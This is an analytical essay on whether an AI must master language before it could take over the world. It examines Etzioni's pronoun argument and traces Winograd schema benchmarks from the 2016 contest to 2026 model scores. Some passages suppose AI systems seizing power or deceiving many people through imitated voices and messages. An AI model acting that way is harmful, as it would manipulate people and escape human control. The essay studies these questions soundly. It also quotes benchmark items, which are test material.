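# Must an AI Master Language Before It Could Take Over the World?

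## What does the argument say, and what would refute it?

The most extreme danger that researchers discuss in connection with artificial intelligence (AI) is takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain decisive and lasting power over humanity against its will. One old reason to doubt this could happen is that rulers, generals and company directors get most things done by speaking and writing to other people, and for most of the history of computing, machines handled ordinary sentences badly. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (December 2021), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recounts a quip by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni: when AI cannot work out what the word "it" stands for in a sentence, "it's hard to believe that it will take over the world."

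Mitchell gives no date or occasion for the remark, so this report relies on her for the wording. She discusses it alongside a 2016 contest in pronoun resolution, the task of working out who or what a word such as "it" or "they" refers to. The winning program got 58% of the sentences right, and guessing would have got about half.

### Etzioni's position in 2016

Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Earlier in 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni said that no program could read and fully understand a paragraph "or even a simple sentence". He called the AI successes of the day "narrow savants", systems that do one small thing superbly and nothing else.

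Etzioni had some evidence from a contest in which his institute offered $50,000 for software that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for months, and none scored above 60%, even though the test included only the multiple-choice part of the exam. The better programs relied on word statistics. If asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could pick the bat because "iron" appears in documents with "electricity" more often than "plastic" does. Etzioni regarded this as educated guessing. He told GeekWire the same year that Go is a closed and artificial game in which people will have no chance against machines, but that machines were "very, very far behind" on something as simple as understanding a sentence.

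His estimates of how far off the danger was varied between interviews. He told Scientific American that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, were decades if not centuries away. In GeekWire, he put the danger "hundreds of years in the future" and said an asteroid strike was likelier. But *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) reports that he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a horizon of fifty or a hundred years and more. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a danger fifty years off falls within the lifetime of people already born. He didn't claim in any of them that takeover was impossible, and he told Scientific American that AI could "absolutely" spell doom over a thousand years. He argued that the danger was distant, and his evidence was that machines were weak at language.

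The best-known reply from that year addressed the claim that superintelligence is far off. Etzioni had polled fellows of the main American AI society on when superintelligence would arrive, and by Carmichael's account, 92.5% of the 80 respondents said never or in more than 25 years. He published the result under a headline denying that experts saw a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They wrote that pointing to a long-term risk is not the same as calling it imminent, and that nobody dismisses climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also recalled that Lord Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from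 atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

The Rutherford story proves little, because with hindsight anyone can find a dismissal that turned out to be wrong. The objection about the poll is sound. But neither responds to the joke about pronouns, and we have to write out the joke's reasoning to see whether it contains a good argument.

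### The argument in steps

*Language understanding* is using knowledge of the world and the speaker to work out what a text means. *Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe, want and know, and to use this to predict their behaviour. A *necessary condition* is something an outcome cannot happen without, though it may not be enough on its own. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

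Bostrom's definition settles part of the question at once. The version that Carmichael quotes lists "social skills" among the fields in which such a system would outdo the best human brains, so a superintelligence has command of language and of other minds by definition. The open question is whether something well short of superintelligence could take over while still bad at language. The argument that it could not runs like this:

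1. A takeover requires influence over people on a large scale.
2. Influence over people requires communication with them.
3. Communication requires language understanding and theory of mind.
4. A system that fails at pronouns lacks language understanding and theory of mind.
5. So a system that fails at pronouns cannot take over.

This is a reconstruction, and a stricter one than Etzioni's "hard to believe" commits him to. Others drew similar conclusions from the same failures. Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* (2020) argued that something must be wrong with the talk of machines charging towards superintelligence if those machines stumble over easy questions about pronouns. (Its account of the contest is doubtful. It has a Google Brain team doing poorly there, while Nextgov's *Easy Questions Computers Are Terrible at Answering* (2016) reported at the time that independent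 students and researchers had submitted all six programs and that Google had stayed out.)

The argument is valid. Let T stand for a takeover, I for large-scale influence, C for communication, U for understanding of language and minds, and P for failure at pronouns. The premises are T → I, I → C, C → U and P → not-U. The first three imply T → U, and adding the fourth gives P → not-T. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. Each premise is a claim without exceptions, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, but each requires a different kind of counterexample.

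**Takeover requires influence over people.** A counterexample would be a system that gained lasting power by controlling machines, money or weapons directly, without needing anyone's cooperation. Etzioni (2017) himself gave a partial one in the lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, pointing out that computer viruses can do massive damage without any intelligence, because they copy themselves from one machine to the next. But wrecking a million computers does not give a virus power over anyone. A full counterexample would have to show lasting control, including control over whoever repairs the power lines.

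**Influence requires communication.** A system could change what people do by changing their surroundings, such as by freezing a bank account, cutting off electricity, or reordering what appears on a screen. Whether these are exceptions depends on how broadly "communication" is defined. If a reordered news feed counts as a message, the premise is close to true by definition, but the claim that all communication requires understanding becomes much less plausible.

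**Communication requires understanding.** Taken literally, this premise was refuted in the 1960s by Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist. As Mitchell notes in the Quanta article, people believed that an understanding being was talking to them even when they knew it was a machine. A defender of the argument has to claim only that understanding is required for the kind of communication a takeover calls for, which is sustained, on a vast scale, and with people who become suspicious and push back. This premise is much better, and Eliza does not refute it. A system would refute it if it had no grasp of meaning or of other minds but still kept large numbers of wary people doing what it needed.

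**Failure at pronouns shows a lack of understanding.** A system that plainly understood people in other settings but did badly on the pronoun questions, perhaps because of their format, would refute this premise. The scores also came from six programs by students and independent researchers, so they are weak evidence about what the largest laboratories could have built in 2016, though Nextgov doubted that even Google had closed the gap. The premise doesn't cover what a pass would show, and Mitchell argues that programs can pass such tests by using statistical shortcuts.

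### The case for surface imitation

The opposing view disputes the step from communication to understanding. In its strongest form, it holds that when a message moves someone, the understanding that matters takes place in the recipient. A father who hears his daughter's voice begging for money supplies the meaning, the fear and the decision himself. Whatever produced the voice only had to make the right sounds and didn't need to know what a daughter is. The same reasoning would apply to a million such calls, which a machine can make.

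Scientific American's *The Erosion of Reality*, an opinion piece from the magazine's former blog network, comes close to this. Its author doubts that superintelligence is the most pressing threat, or even that anyone can build it, and worries more about "comparatively dumb AIs" that interfere with people's grasp of facts. The essay says that programs can already mimic voices almost perfectly, and that writing style, photographs and video will be next. It gives hypothetical examples of software that tricks people out of their personal details, fabricates a double who commits crimes in their name, or sways their votes.

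Its most useful observation is that animals often deceive one another, and can do so without any notion of what their victims believe. Harmless species look like poisonous ones, others puff up their feathers to seem larger, and some leave their young for strangers to raise. Natural selection produced these deceptions because they work.

But natural selection produced it through enormous numbers of variants, most of which died. A program that replaces understanding with trial and error likewise needs many attempts and must be able to withstand many failures. A mass fraud can, since the caller loses almost nothing when someone hangs up. In an attempt on a government, though, a single clumsy approach may put everyone on guard. Much of the dispute depends on which of these two situations a takeover would resemble more.

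The essay also describes a danger well short of takeover, the use of AI to exploit people and societies. It calls such exploitation an ancient human pattern, and in its account there is usually a person who wants the money or the votes. A reader can accept all of this and still find takeover far-fetched. Etzioni, in the 2017 lecture, granted that bots had passed as people during the most recent American election, and he wanted a rule requiring AI systems to disclose what they are. Terry Winograd, the computer scientist whose example sentences inspired the pronoun contest, takes a similar position in *What's up with AI* (2025). He lists the erosion of trust in media and information among the problems people already face, and regards talk of an AI apocalypse as a distraction from them. To threaten the argument's conclusion, the opposing view must also show how deceiving many individuals would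 lead to lasting power.

### Four things "must first master" can mean

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether AI "must first master" language, because the phrase has at least four meanings.

On one reading, an AI's takeover attempt could succeed only if the AI had command of language when it made the attempt. This is the claim in the numbered premises. One credible route to takeover that uses no language at any step would refute it.

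*It comes earlier in development.* On this reading, the argument forecasts that engineers will get machines to understand language before they get them to do anything that threatens humanity. Etzioni's later writing fits this reading best. In 2020 he proposed a set of "canaries", achievements that would warn of human-level AI. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, these included limited versions of the Turing test (the test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation), with pronoun questions as an example. The forecast could be right even if language were useless for seizing power, so long as the two abilities tended to arrive in that order. It would be wrong if a dangerous ability came first. It would also be of little use if the danger followed soon after the warning. The forum post objects that Etzioni assumes ample time between the warning and human-level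 AI, and that anyone who expects a short interval should start worrying much sooner. Even if seizing power does depend on language, both abilities could arrive in the same year.

*It has to reach human level.* Etzioni's standard in 2016 was a ten-year-old who can read a chapter and answer questions about it. But a takeover might require less than that, if crude messages sent in bulk were enough, or much more, if the AI had to persuade experienced officials who were expecting a trick. A system that did clearly worse than people on language tests but still persuaded large numbers of them would be evidence against this reading.

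*The whole system must have language.* A program that is good at planning but hopeless at conversation could pass its messages through a separate language model, or leave the talking to a human accomplice. Etzioni considers narrow savants one at a time, and AlphaGo on its own was certainly harmless, but several savants working together are harder to dismiss. This possibility refutes the claim that the AI itself must master language. It does not remove the need for language altogether, since some part of the system, human or machine, has to understand people, and the planner has to communicate its instructions to any accomplice.

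### What follows once a system passes

If all the premises are true, the argument establishes only that a system that fails at pronouns cannot take over. It doesn't show whether a system that succeeds at them could, just as the fact that fire needs oxygen doesn't show whether a room with air in it will burn. Mastering pronouns would remove one obstacle, and how close the system then was to taking over would depend on how many others remained and how hard they were to overcome.

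This matters because the scores later rose above 58%. By the time Mitchell wrote in 2021, language models matched people on one standard set of pronoun questions. A defender of the argument could answer that high scores do not prove understanding and that the obstacle remains. Etzioni told Stanford HAI in October 2020 that GPT-3, then the best-known language model, "resoundingly" did not understand a single sentence as a child does. Or the defender could give up the point about language and name another condition that AI has not met. Etzioni offers one in Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), the record of a panel at Aspen, where he says that fears of AI taking over the world assume a being with its own will and initiative, and that AI is a tool.

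## Why did resolving a pronoun look like a test of understanding?

The argument's fourth premise is that an AI that fails at resolving pronouns lacks understanding in general. That is a lot to conclude from such a small task, but Mitchell wrote in Quanta Magazine that researchers had adopted one set of pronoun questions as perhaps the best way to assess machine understanding. They chose it because of how the questions work.

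### Two sentences, one word apart

In 2012, the computer scientists Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The machine has to identify what is too big in the first sentence (the trophy) and what is too small in the second (the suitcase). Most readers get both right without noticing that "it" could have referred to either.

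A pair like this is a *Winograd schema*. Each sentence mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two men, two objects or two groups, followed by a pronoun that fits both, so the question has exactly two possible answers. Replacing the *special word* (here "big") with an alternate ("small") switches the correct answer and still leaves a sensible sentence. The two words don't have to be opposites. In "Paul tried to call George, but he wasn't successful," "he" is Paul, but changing "successful" to "available" makes "he" George.

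Grammar can't settle these questions, because the pronoun agrees with both nouns and the two sentences have the same structure. Suppose a program always chooses the subject of the first clause. It picks the trophy both times and is right once. Any rule that ignores the special word will also get one of the two right, because it gives the same answer to both sentences when the correct answers differ. If an examiner draws one sentence at random from each pair, such a rule will therefore score 50% on average, the same as tossing a coin. Levesque and colleagues were right to think fifty questions would be enough to rule out guessing, since the chance of getting 45 or more correct by tossing a coin is about two in a billion.

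Without the pairing, always choosing the subject would be a useful trick. Levesque and colleagues cite earlier findings that an ambiguous pronoun in ordinary prose refers to the subject of the preceding sentence more often than to the object.

### What a reader has to know

To answer the trophy question, a reader has to know that when a thing doesn't fit inside a container, either the thing is too big or the container is too small. The reader also has to realise that the trophy is supposed to go into the suitcase. Levesque and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could manage this.

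The example that gave Winograd schemas their name has been described as "university-level". It is a variant of a sentence Terry Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. To work this out, a reader needs knowledge that neither version states: councils grant permits and worry about public order, demonstrations sometimes turn violent, and officials tend to refuse what they fear. The second version also requires knowing that people who call for violence give officials a reason to turn them down.

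Bennett concluded in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1* that resolving this example takes a rich ontology (a formal inventory of the kinds of things there are and how they relate), detailed common-sense knowledge and special methods of inference. Bennett also found that resolving it depends heavily on a preference for coherent readings. Logic alone doesn't rule out the other reading. As Levesque and colleagues admit, the councillors of some bizarre town might advocate violence themselves and refuse the permit to make the point.

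The difference between the two examples matters for the question of takeover. The councilmen sentence requires theory of mind, because a reader must work out what one group expects of another and why it acts as it does. The trophy sentence requires only knowledge of containers, so a machine's failures on sentences like it would not show how well the machine understands people. The organisers of the later contest knew that a program could be much better at one kind of question than the other. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz describe a hypothetical program that gets 65% of the spatial questions right but only 15% of the social ones. They planned to label questions by subject because an overall score would hide such differences.

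### Keeping out word association

Some pairs switch their answer correctly but are still useless as a test. One example is "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternate word. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence and pick the noun that appears more often near the adjective in a large collection of text. Etzioni's science-test programs did much the same when they matched "iron" with "electricity".

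Other cases are less obvious. If a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, "it" could refer to either vehicle, but writers mention speed far more often with racecars, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

They wanted every schema to be *Google-proof*, meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably find the right answer. In one of their examples, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received". Both verbs appear near much the same words, so counting neighbouring words doesn't help. They also thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer in the councillors example.

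They had little evidence for this. In some doubtful cases they compared the number of pages Google returned for different phrases, but they warned that such counts are notoriously unreliable. Designers can also test a question only against methods that already exist. In 2012, a Google-proof question was one that simple word counts couldn't answer. Nobody could guarantee that it would defeat every program later trained on text, and by 2019 several such programs were scoring above 90%, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

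### Why the designers didn't just talk to the machine

Levesque and colleagues had several complaints about the Turing test, the established alternative. A machine can pass only by pretending to be a person, because the judge may ask about its height or its parents. It can also dodge questions. The winning programs in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the test, got through five-minute chats with jokes and canned small talk. And two judges may disagree about the same transcript. A schema has one right answer, needs no expert to mark it and can't be dodged.

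Two years later, in a much-publicised case, a chatbot that claimed to be a 13-year-old called Eugene Goostman persuaded ten of thirty judges that it was human, again in five minutes. Morgenstern and colleagues attributed this to its skill at shallow conversation.

The designers deliberately designed their test so that it didn't involve keeping up a false identity in front of suspicious people. That was sensible for measuring understanding, but a takeover might require something close to that skill. Goostman showed a little of it without the knowledge that a serious conversation takes. This counts slightly against the premise that communication requires understanding, though five minutes of conversation with nothing at stake is very different from sustained influence.

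### The 2016 contest

Nuance Communications, a company working on conversational software, sponsored the contest and offered $25,000 to any program that reached human level. The contest was held in July 2016 at a large AI conference in New York. The organisers had planned two rounds, with schemas only in the second. The first had sixty pronoun questions, mostly taken from published prose, such as "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." Morgenstern and colleagues explain that they wanted questions that were easier to obtain for screening entrants, because good schemas are hard to write and they expected to run the contest repeatedly. A program needed 90% to reach the second round.

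In the official results, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, list six programs from four teams:

| Entrant | Approach | Correct out of 60 | After correction of the input file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu's team, University of Science and Technology of China, program 1 | Deep learning | 28 | 29 |
| The same team, program 2 | Deep learning | 29 | 35 |
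| The same team, program 3 | Deep learning | 27 | 35 |
| Nicos Isaak, Open University of Cyprus | Knowledge gathered from the web, with a probabilistic engine | 29 | – |
| Patrick Dhondt, independent | Hand-written common-sense rules | 27 | – |
| Denis Robert, independent | Logical inference | 19 | – |

Liu's programs learned from text which events tend to go together, such as a robbery and an arrest.

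The first reports gave a lower winning score. MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots' Stupidity* (2016) reported that the two best entrants scored 48%, against 45% for guessing, and that Liu's team claimed almost 60% after fixing a fault in how its system read the questions. According to the organisers, unexpected punctuation in the input file had affected a handful of questions, and two of Liu's programs got 35 out of 60 (58.33%) on the corrected file.

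The famous score of 58% was far below the 90% needed to advance, and also below the 65% that the rules on the organisers' website, Commonsense Reasoning, set for some smaller prizes. The organisers therefore never held the second round. The score came from passages of prose, without the pairing that makes Winograd schemas hard to solve with simple rules, and no program in the contest answered a set of these schemas.

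The chance rate was also lower than the "about half" that a two-way choice would give, because some pronouns had more than two candidates. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) calculated it in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* for the 108 questions from which they chose the final sixty. Of these, 74 had two candidates, 27 had three, four had four and three had five, so random guessing would give an average of 74/2 + 27/3 + 4/4 + 3/5 = 47.6 right answers, or 44%. The organiser Charlie Ortiz also gives 44% for the contest itself in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*.

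At that rate, a guesser would get about 26 out of 60, with a standard deviation of about four. A score of 29 could easily be luck. A score of 35 is a little over two standard deviations above chance, so it probably wasn't luck alone, although it was the best result from six programs. Human volunteers averaged 91% on the larger pool.

The contest also drew fewer entrants than it might have. On his blog Artificial Detective, Dhondt complains that the organisers announced the change from schemas to prose only weeks before the deadline and that several would-be entrants then dropped out. Some American universities that had reported scores above 70% on schemas didn't take part.

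Journalists nevertheless found the result comforting. Quartz's *Easy questions that computers are terrible at answering*, which also appeared on Nextgov, opens with the fear of a robot takeover and presents the contest as good news. Quartz reported that no program got more than half the questions right and that this was the same as guessing, since each question had two possible answers. Quartz was wrong about both the best score and the number of possible answers.

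### From a wrong answer to a lack of understanding

Levesque and colleagues mostly made claims about what passing their test would show. The strongest was that anything that passes is very probably thinking in the full sense that people do. They preferred the weaker claim that it behaves in a way we would call thinking in a person. They also wrote that a program that gets the answers wrong obviously has "serious gaps in its understanding".

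Gaps alone don't establish Premise 4. We can infer a general lack of understanding from a wrong answer only if we assume that missing knowledge caused the error and that other tasks require the same knowledge.

The designers had a case for the second assumption. Morgenstern and colleagues argued that the common sense needed to pass would also support planning, diagnosis and understanding stories. It would also help with translation, they said, where Google's program often chose the wrong gender for French pronouns, presumably because it couldn't identify what they referred to. Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that one idea behind the contest was that any program presented as intelligent will need common sense. This is plausible for a fact as basic as what fits inside what, which people need when loading a van as well as when reading about trophies. And since the questions draw on many everyday facts,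 a program that fails across the whole range probably lacks many of them.

But many of the errors weren't caused by missing knowledge. When Dhondt went through his program's answers one by one, he found that it had taken the name "Edward" for a word like "backward" and shortened it to "Ed", so it worked out the right person and then couldn't find him among the options. The phrase "under his wing", used of a man and a boy, also confused it because people don't have wings. Dhondt blamed most of the mistakes on grammar, long sentences and the file format. He also thought Robert's score was below chance largely because that program couldn't handle more than two candidates. Liu's two best programs lost six and eight questions to stray punctuation alone.

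The correct answers from Dhondt's program were no better a guide to common sense. He counted 29, two more than the official table, and 21 of them came from rules about grammar and continuity, such as assuming that whoever was acting in one sentence is still acting in the next. When he switched off every common-sense rule except continuity, the total stayed the same, though he thought the program was now often right for the wrong reasons.

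The human trial provides a check on premise 4 as well. Three of the nineteen people who took the prose questions scored 76%, 77% and 80%, well short of the 90% that the organisers treated as near-human. All three were computer science students at New York University who weren't native English speakers. Nobody would conclude that they had no grasp of how people think. All three also took a set of schemas and did better there, with 92%, 91% and 87% respectively, so the old-fashioned prose was probably part of what held them back. (They still did much better than any of the programs.)

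The second assumption is also disputable. Programs had already beaten the best people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without the common sense that schemas require. Ortiz himself lists these victories as successes in limited domains. The philosopher Browning argues in *Making Common Sense* that an AI will develop whatever representations of the world its own tasks require. If so, a program built to break into computer networks could have an excellent model of networks without knowing anything about luggage.

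In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) argue that pronoun questions seemed to test common sense only because researchers held a view, common in early AI, that understanding a sentence depends on a store of knowledge about the world. Without that view, they write, the questions appear to test only linguistic competence, and no test made of language is likely to reveal much about common sense or genuine intelligence. They wrote this after machines had passed, to explain why passing meant so little, but their argument is just as much a reason to doubt that a machine that fails lacks common sense.

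It weakens the argument about takeover less than it weakens the designers' hopes for their test. A machine that lacks linguistic competence will still have trouble dealing with people, whatever else it knows. But Dhondt points out that much can be said without ambiguity. A program that writes its own messages can repeat the noun instead of using a pronoun, though it can't make people do the same when they reply.

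Premise 4 would have stronger support if a machine failed on many kinds of question, including questions about people's motives, after someone had ruled out faults of grammar and format. The published totals from 2016 don't separate failures by kind of question or show which came from grammar or format. The six programs almost certainly lacked any broad understanding of language or people, but their methods are better evidence of this than their totals. They applied a few dozen hand-written rules or matched events that often occur together.

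## Can machines now resolve pronouns, and what does that show?

The programs of 2016 were replaced by *language models*, which learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Between 2018 and 2021, these models' scores on resolving pronouns rose from a little above chance to close to those of people, without anyone having to write down facts about trophies or town councils.

### How the test fell

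Researchers mostly measured progress on a standard set of 273 sentences from hand-written Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues, whose group includes two of the challenge's designers, collected the published results. The system that won in 2016 got 52.8% of this set right, so it would probably have done even worse on the schemas than on the prose it faced at the contest. Programs based on logic could reason about the sentences, but only after someone had translated the English for them. One solved 84.2% of a nearly identical set when people prepared the sentences and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared them.

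Language models skip the translation because they work on the words directly. The survey gives these scores:

| Year | System | Extra training on pronoun questions | Standard set of 273 | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Custom-built language models | No | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% | – |
| 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
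| 2020 | UnifiedQA | Yes | – | 89.4% |
| 2021 | UNICORN | Yes | – | 91.3% |

(WinoGrande, described below, is a larger and harder collection.) People averaged between 90% and 96% in most trials on sets like these. Kocijan and colleagues date the rise from 72.5% to 90.1% to the six months from May to November 2019. GPT-3's slightly lower score is arguably more impressive, because nobody had trained it specifically on pronoun questions.

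The highest score came on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that includes its own set of schemas. Mitchell wrote in Quanta Magazine at the end of 2021 that the best models got about 97% of these schemas right, roughly the same as people. The test portion has only about 145 sentences, so 97% means four or five mistakes.

An earlier collection, GLUE, had used the same sentences in another format. The model had to decide, for example, whether "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from the sentence about the councilmen. In 2018, systems built on BERT did no better at this than a program that always gives the most common answer. The next year, Kocijan and others turned the items back into ordinary pronoun questions, added some training on similar material, and reached 74.7%. Part of the failure, as with the punctuation faults of 2016, came from the test's format.

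### How a model picks its answer

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole sentence. To put a pronoun question to such a model, a researcher replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because *the trophy* is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because *the suitcase* is too big.

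Whichever sentence the model finds more probable counts as its answer. Nobody asks it for a reason.

Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences can favor the wrong answer because one noun is more common than the other. Suppose that after "because", the model gives "the trophy" a probability of 0.02 and "the suitcase" 0.05, since people write about suitcases more often. Suppose also that it gives "is too big" a probability of 0.03 after "the trophy" and 0.02 after "the suitcase". The products are 0.0006 and 0.0010, so the model wrongly picks the suitcase. If the researcher compares only the probabilities of "is too big" after each noun, the model correctly picks the trophy.

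This second method is called partial scoring. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues note in *WinoWhat* (2025) that it gives better results than whole-sentence scoring and that a widely used software package for testing models relies on it. The same model can therefore get different scores on the same sentences, depending on the scoring method.

### The sports car and the mail truck

Mitchell's example of a shortcut is this pair:

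- The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster.
- The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower.

"It" refers to the sports car in the first sentence and the mail truck in the second. A model trained on a lot of English will have learned to associate "sports car" with "fast" and "mail truck" with "slow". These associations are enough to give the right answer both times, without any understanding of what it means for one vehicle to pass another.

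Pairing the sentences was supposed to prevent tricks, but it only defeats rules that ignore the special word, and this shortcut uses that word. Swapping the vehicles would expose the shortcut. If the mail truck passed the sports car because "it" was going faster, the association would still point to the sports car, which is wrong. Gevers and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which scores fell after similar changes. One switched the positions of the two candidates where the sentence allowed it, and the other chose candidates with stronger associations to the wrong answer.

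Human annotators found that simple associations of this kind are enough to resolve the pronoun in 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a man has sold his house, bought a new one and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. A Google search in 2021 reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for the same phrase with "new". A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would average 37 + 118 = 155 correct answers, or 57%. Simple associations fall far short of explaining a score of 90%, though a large model may use subtler ones that no annotator would notice.

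Yanai Elazar and others blamed leftover associations of this kind, along with lax scoring and leakage of answers from the training text. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped considerably. But Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis covers systems trained specifically for the task, and not models like GPT-3 that did well without such training.

### WinoGrande

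In 2019, researchers at Etzioni's Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to repair the test with WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences. Writing that many would have been impractical for experts, since Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas, managed about three an hour.

The researchers hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write pairs of sentences. They gave each worker a random topic, to keep the sentences varied, and told them to avoid pairs that word association could solve. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, three other workers then checked each pair. The researchers kept a pair if at least two checkers chose the right answers, all three found the options unambiguous, and word association wasn't enough to find the answer.

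The researchers then filtered the sentences automatically. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and trained many very simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a random part of the collection. If more than three-quarters of the classifiers got a sentence right, the researchers assumed it contained a giveaway and made it a candidate for removal. They repeated this until 12,282 sentences were left.

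At first the repair seemed to work. The best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1% on the new sentences, against 94% for people. Yejin Choi, who led the project, told MIT Technology Review that the 90% on the old set was "just a data-set-specific achievement", and she expected that further progress would need something besides deep learning. Then larger models came along and scored 84.6%, 89.4% and 91.3%, all by 2021. Mitchell attributes the rise almost entirely to the size of the models and their training data. (GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing just a few worked examples.)

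The sentences also had faults. Davis called many of the published examples "seriously flawed". Kocijan and colleagues quote one in which a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", which gives away the answer. In another, one man has bipolar disorder and the other has anxiety, and the question is who "had terrible nerves". Choi replied that people could still answer the questions and that a robust model should too. That is a fair reply to complaints about clumsy grammar, but it doesn't address questions that give away their answers.

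### Counting pairs

The filter assessed sentences one at a time, so it often removed one half of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues report that 56% of the filtered questions have no twin, so those questions lack the protection that pairing gave.

Stricter marking restores it, at least for the pairs that remain. A system gets credit for a pair only if it answers both sentences correctly. A system that always picks the first noun gets one sentence right in every pair, so it scores 50% on individual sentences and 0% on pairs. Random guessing also averages 50% on individual sentences, but it averages 25% on pairs.

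A system that gets 90% of the items right makes 20 mistakes. If they fall two to a pair, it gets 10 pairs wrong and scores 90% on pairs. If each falls in a different pair, it gets 20 pairs wrong and scores 80%. In general, a system that gets a share *a* of the items right, with *a* at least one half, scores between 2*a* − 1 and *a* on pairs. A score at the bottom of this range suggests that the system often picks the same noun whichever special word is used.

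Mitchell reports that in a follow-up study, models marked on complete pairs did much worse than people. So the 90% on single items overstated how well those models tracked the word that mattered. But paired marking can still miss a shortcut. A model using the sports car shortcut would get both halves of that pair right and earn full credit.

### Where things stand in 2026

Today's best models resolve clear pronouns in short English texts at least as well as most people do. They are much worse at recognising when a pronoun has no clear answer. In long documents, specialised software still does better. It's uncertain how well today's best models would handle reworded schemas, because the most careful test of rewording used older models.

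The best recent evidence that machines can resolve pronouns comes from ordinary internet writing. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, took 174 uses of "they" from Reddit comments and asked people and models whether each one referred to a group, to no one in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to a specific individual. In one comment, somebody complains that they see "them" post on social media but got no answer to a personal email. Readers can tell that "them" is a single artist only from an earlier comment. The best of more than 40 model set-ups, running Kimi K3, got 94.5% right, while the majority vote of the human annotators got 86.2%. Only one of the 73 people who took part did better than the model, with 95.7%.

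The comparison favours the machine a little. Kimi K3 was the best of many set-ups, the task also tested how well the annotators could apply a linguist's categories after reading a 250-word explanation, and Hartmann left out cases that were ambiguous even in context. Still, the sentences are real ones that nobody wrote to suit a test, and many contain uses of "they" that older collections lack. When Hartmann gave a similar task to GPT-3 in 2022, the results were disappointing.

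Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came at the end. The trophy sentence would become something like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___." Every model did worse overall on the new versions. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest OPT model's from 69% to 58%. If the models had been relying on the situation each sentence describes, the rewording should have made little difference.

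But the scoring changed along with the wording. With the blank at the end, no words follow the noun, so Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities of the nouns, which they regard as the better measure. A model may then favor the more common noun, as in the example with invented numbers above. Because the wording and scoring changed together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from each. Their result for Gemma 2 27B on the original sentences, 66%, is far below the 83.7% its developers reported, which also suggests that scores depend heavily on the method. All of these models were well behind the leading ones by 2026.

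The original schemas have been on the web since the early 2010s, and Gevers and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of them are in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. In a sample of 100, Llama 2 70B scored 88% on the original wording and 66% on the new wording. This was a bigger fall than on WinoGrande, as one would expect if the model had partly memorised the old sentences. Leakage into training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 22 of the 1,267 WinoGrande sentences that Gevers and colleagues checked were in RedPajama, and models did not do significantly better on those 22.

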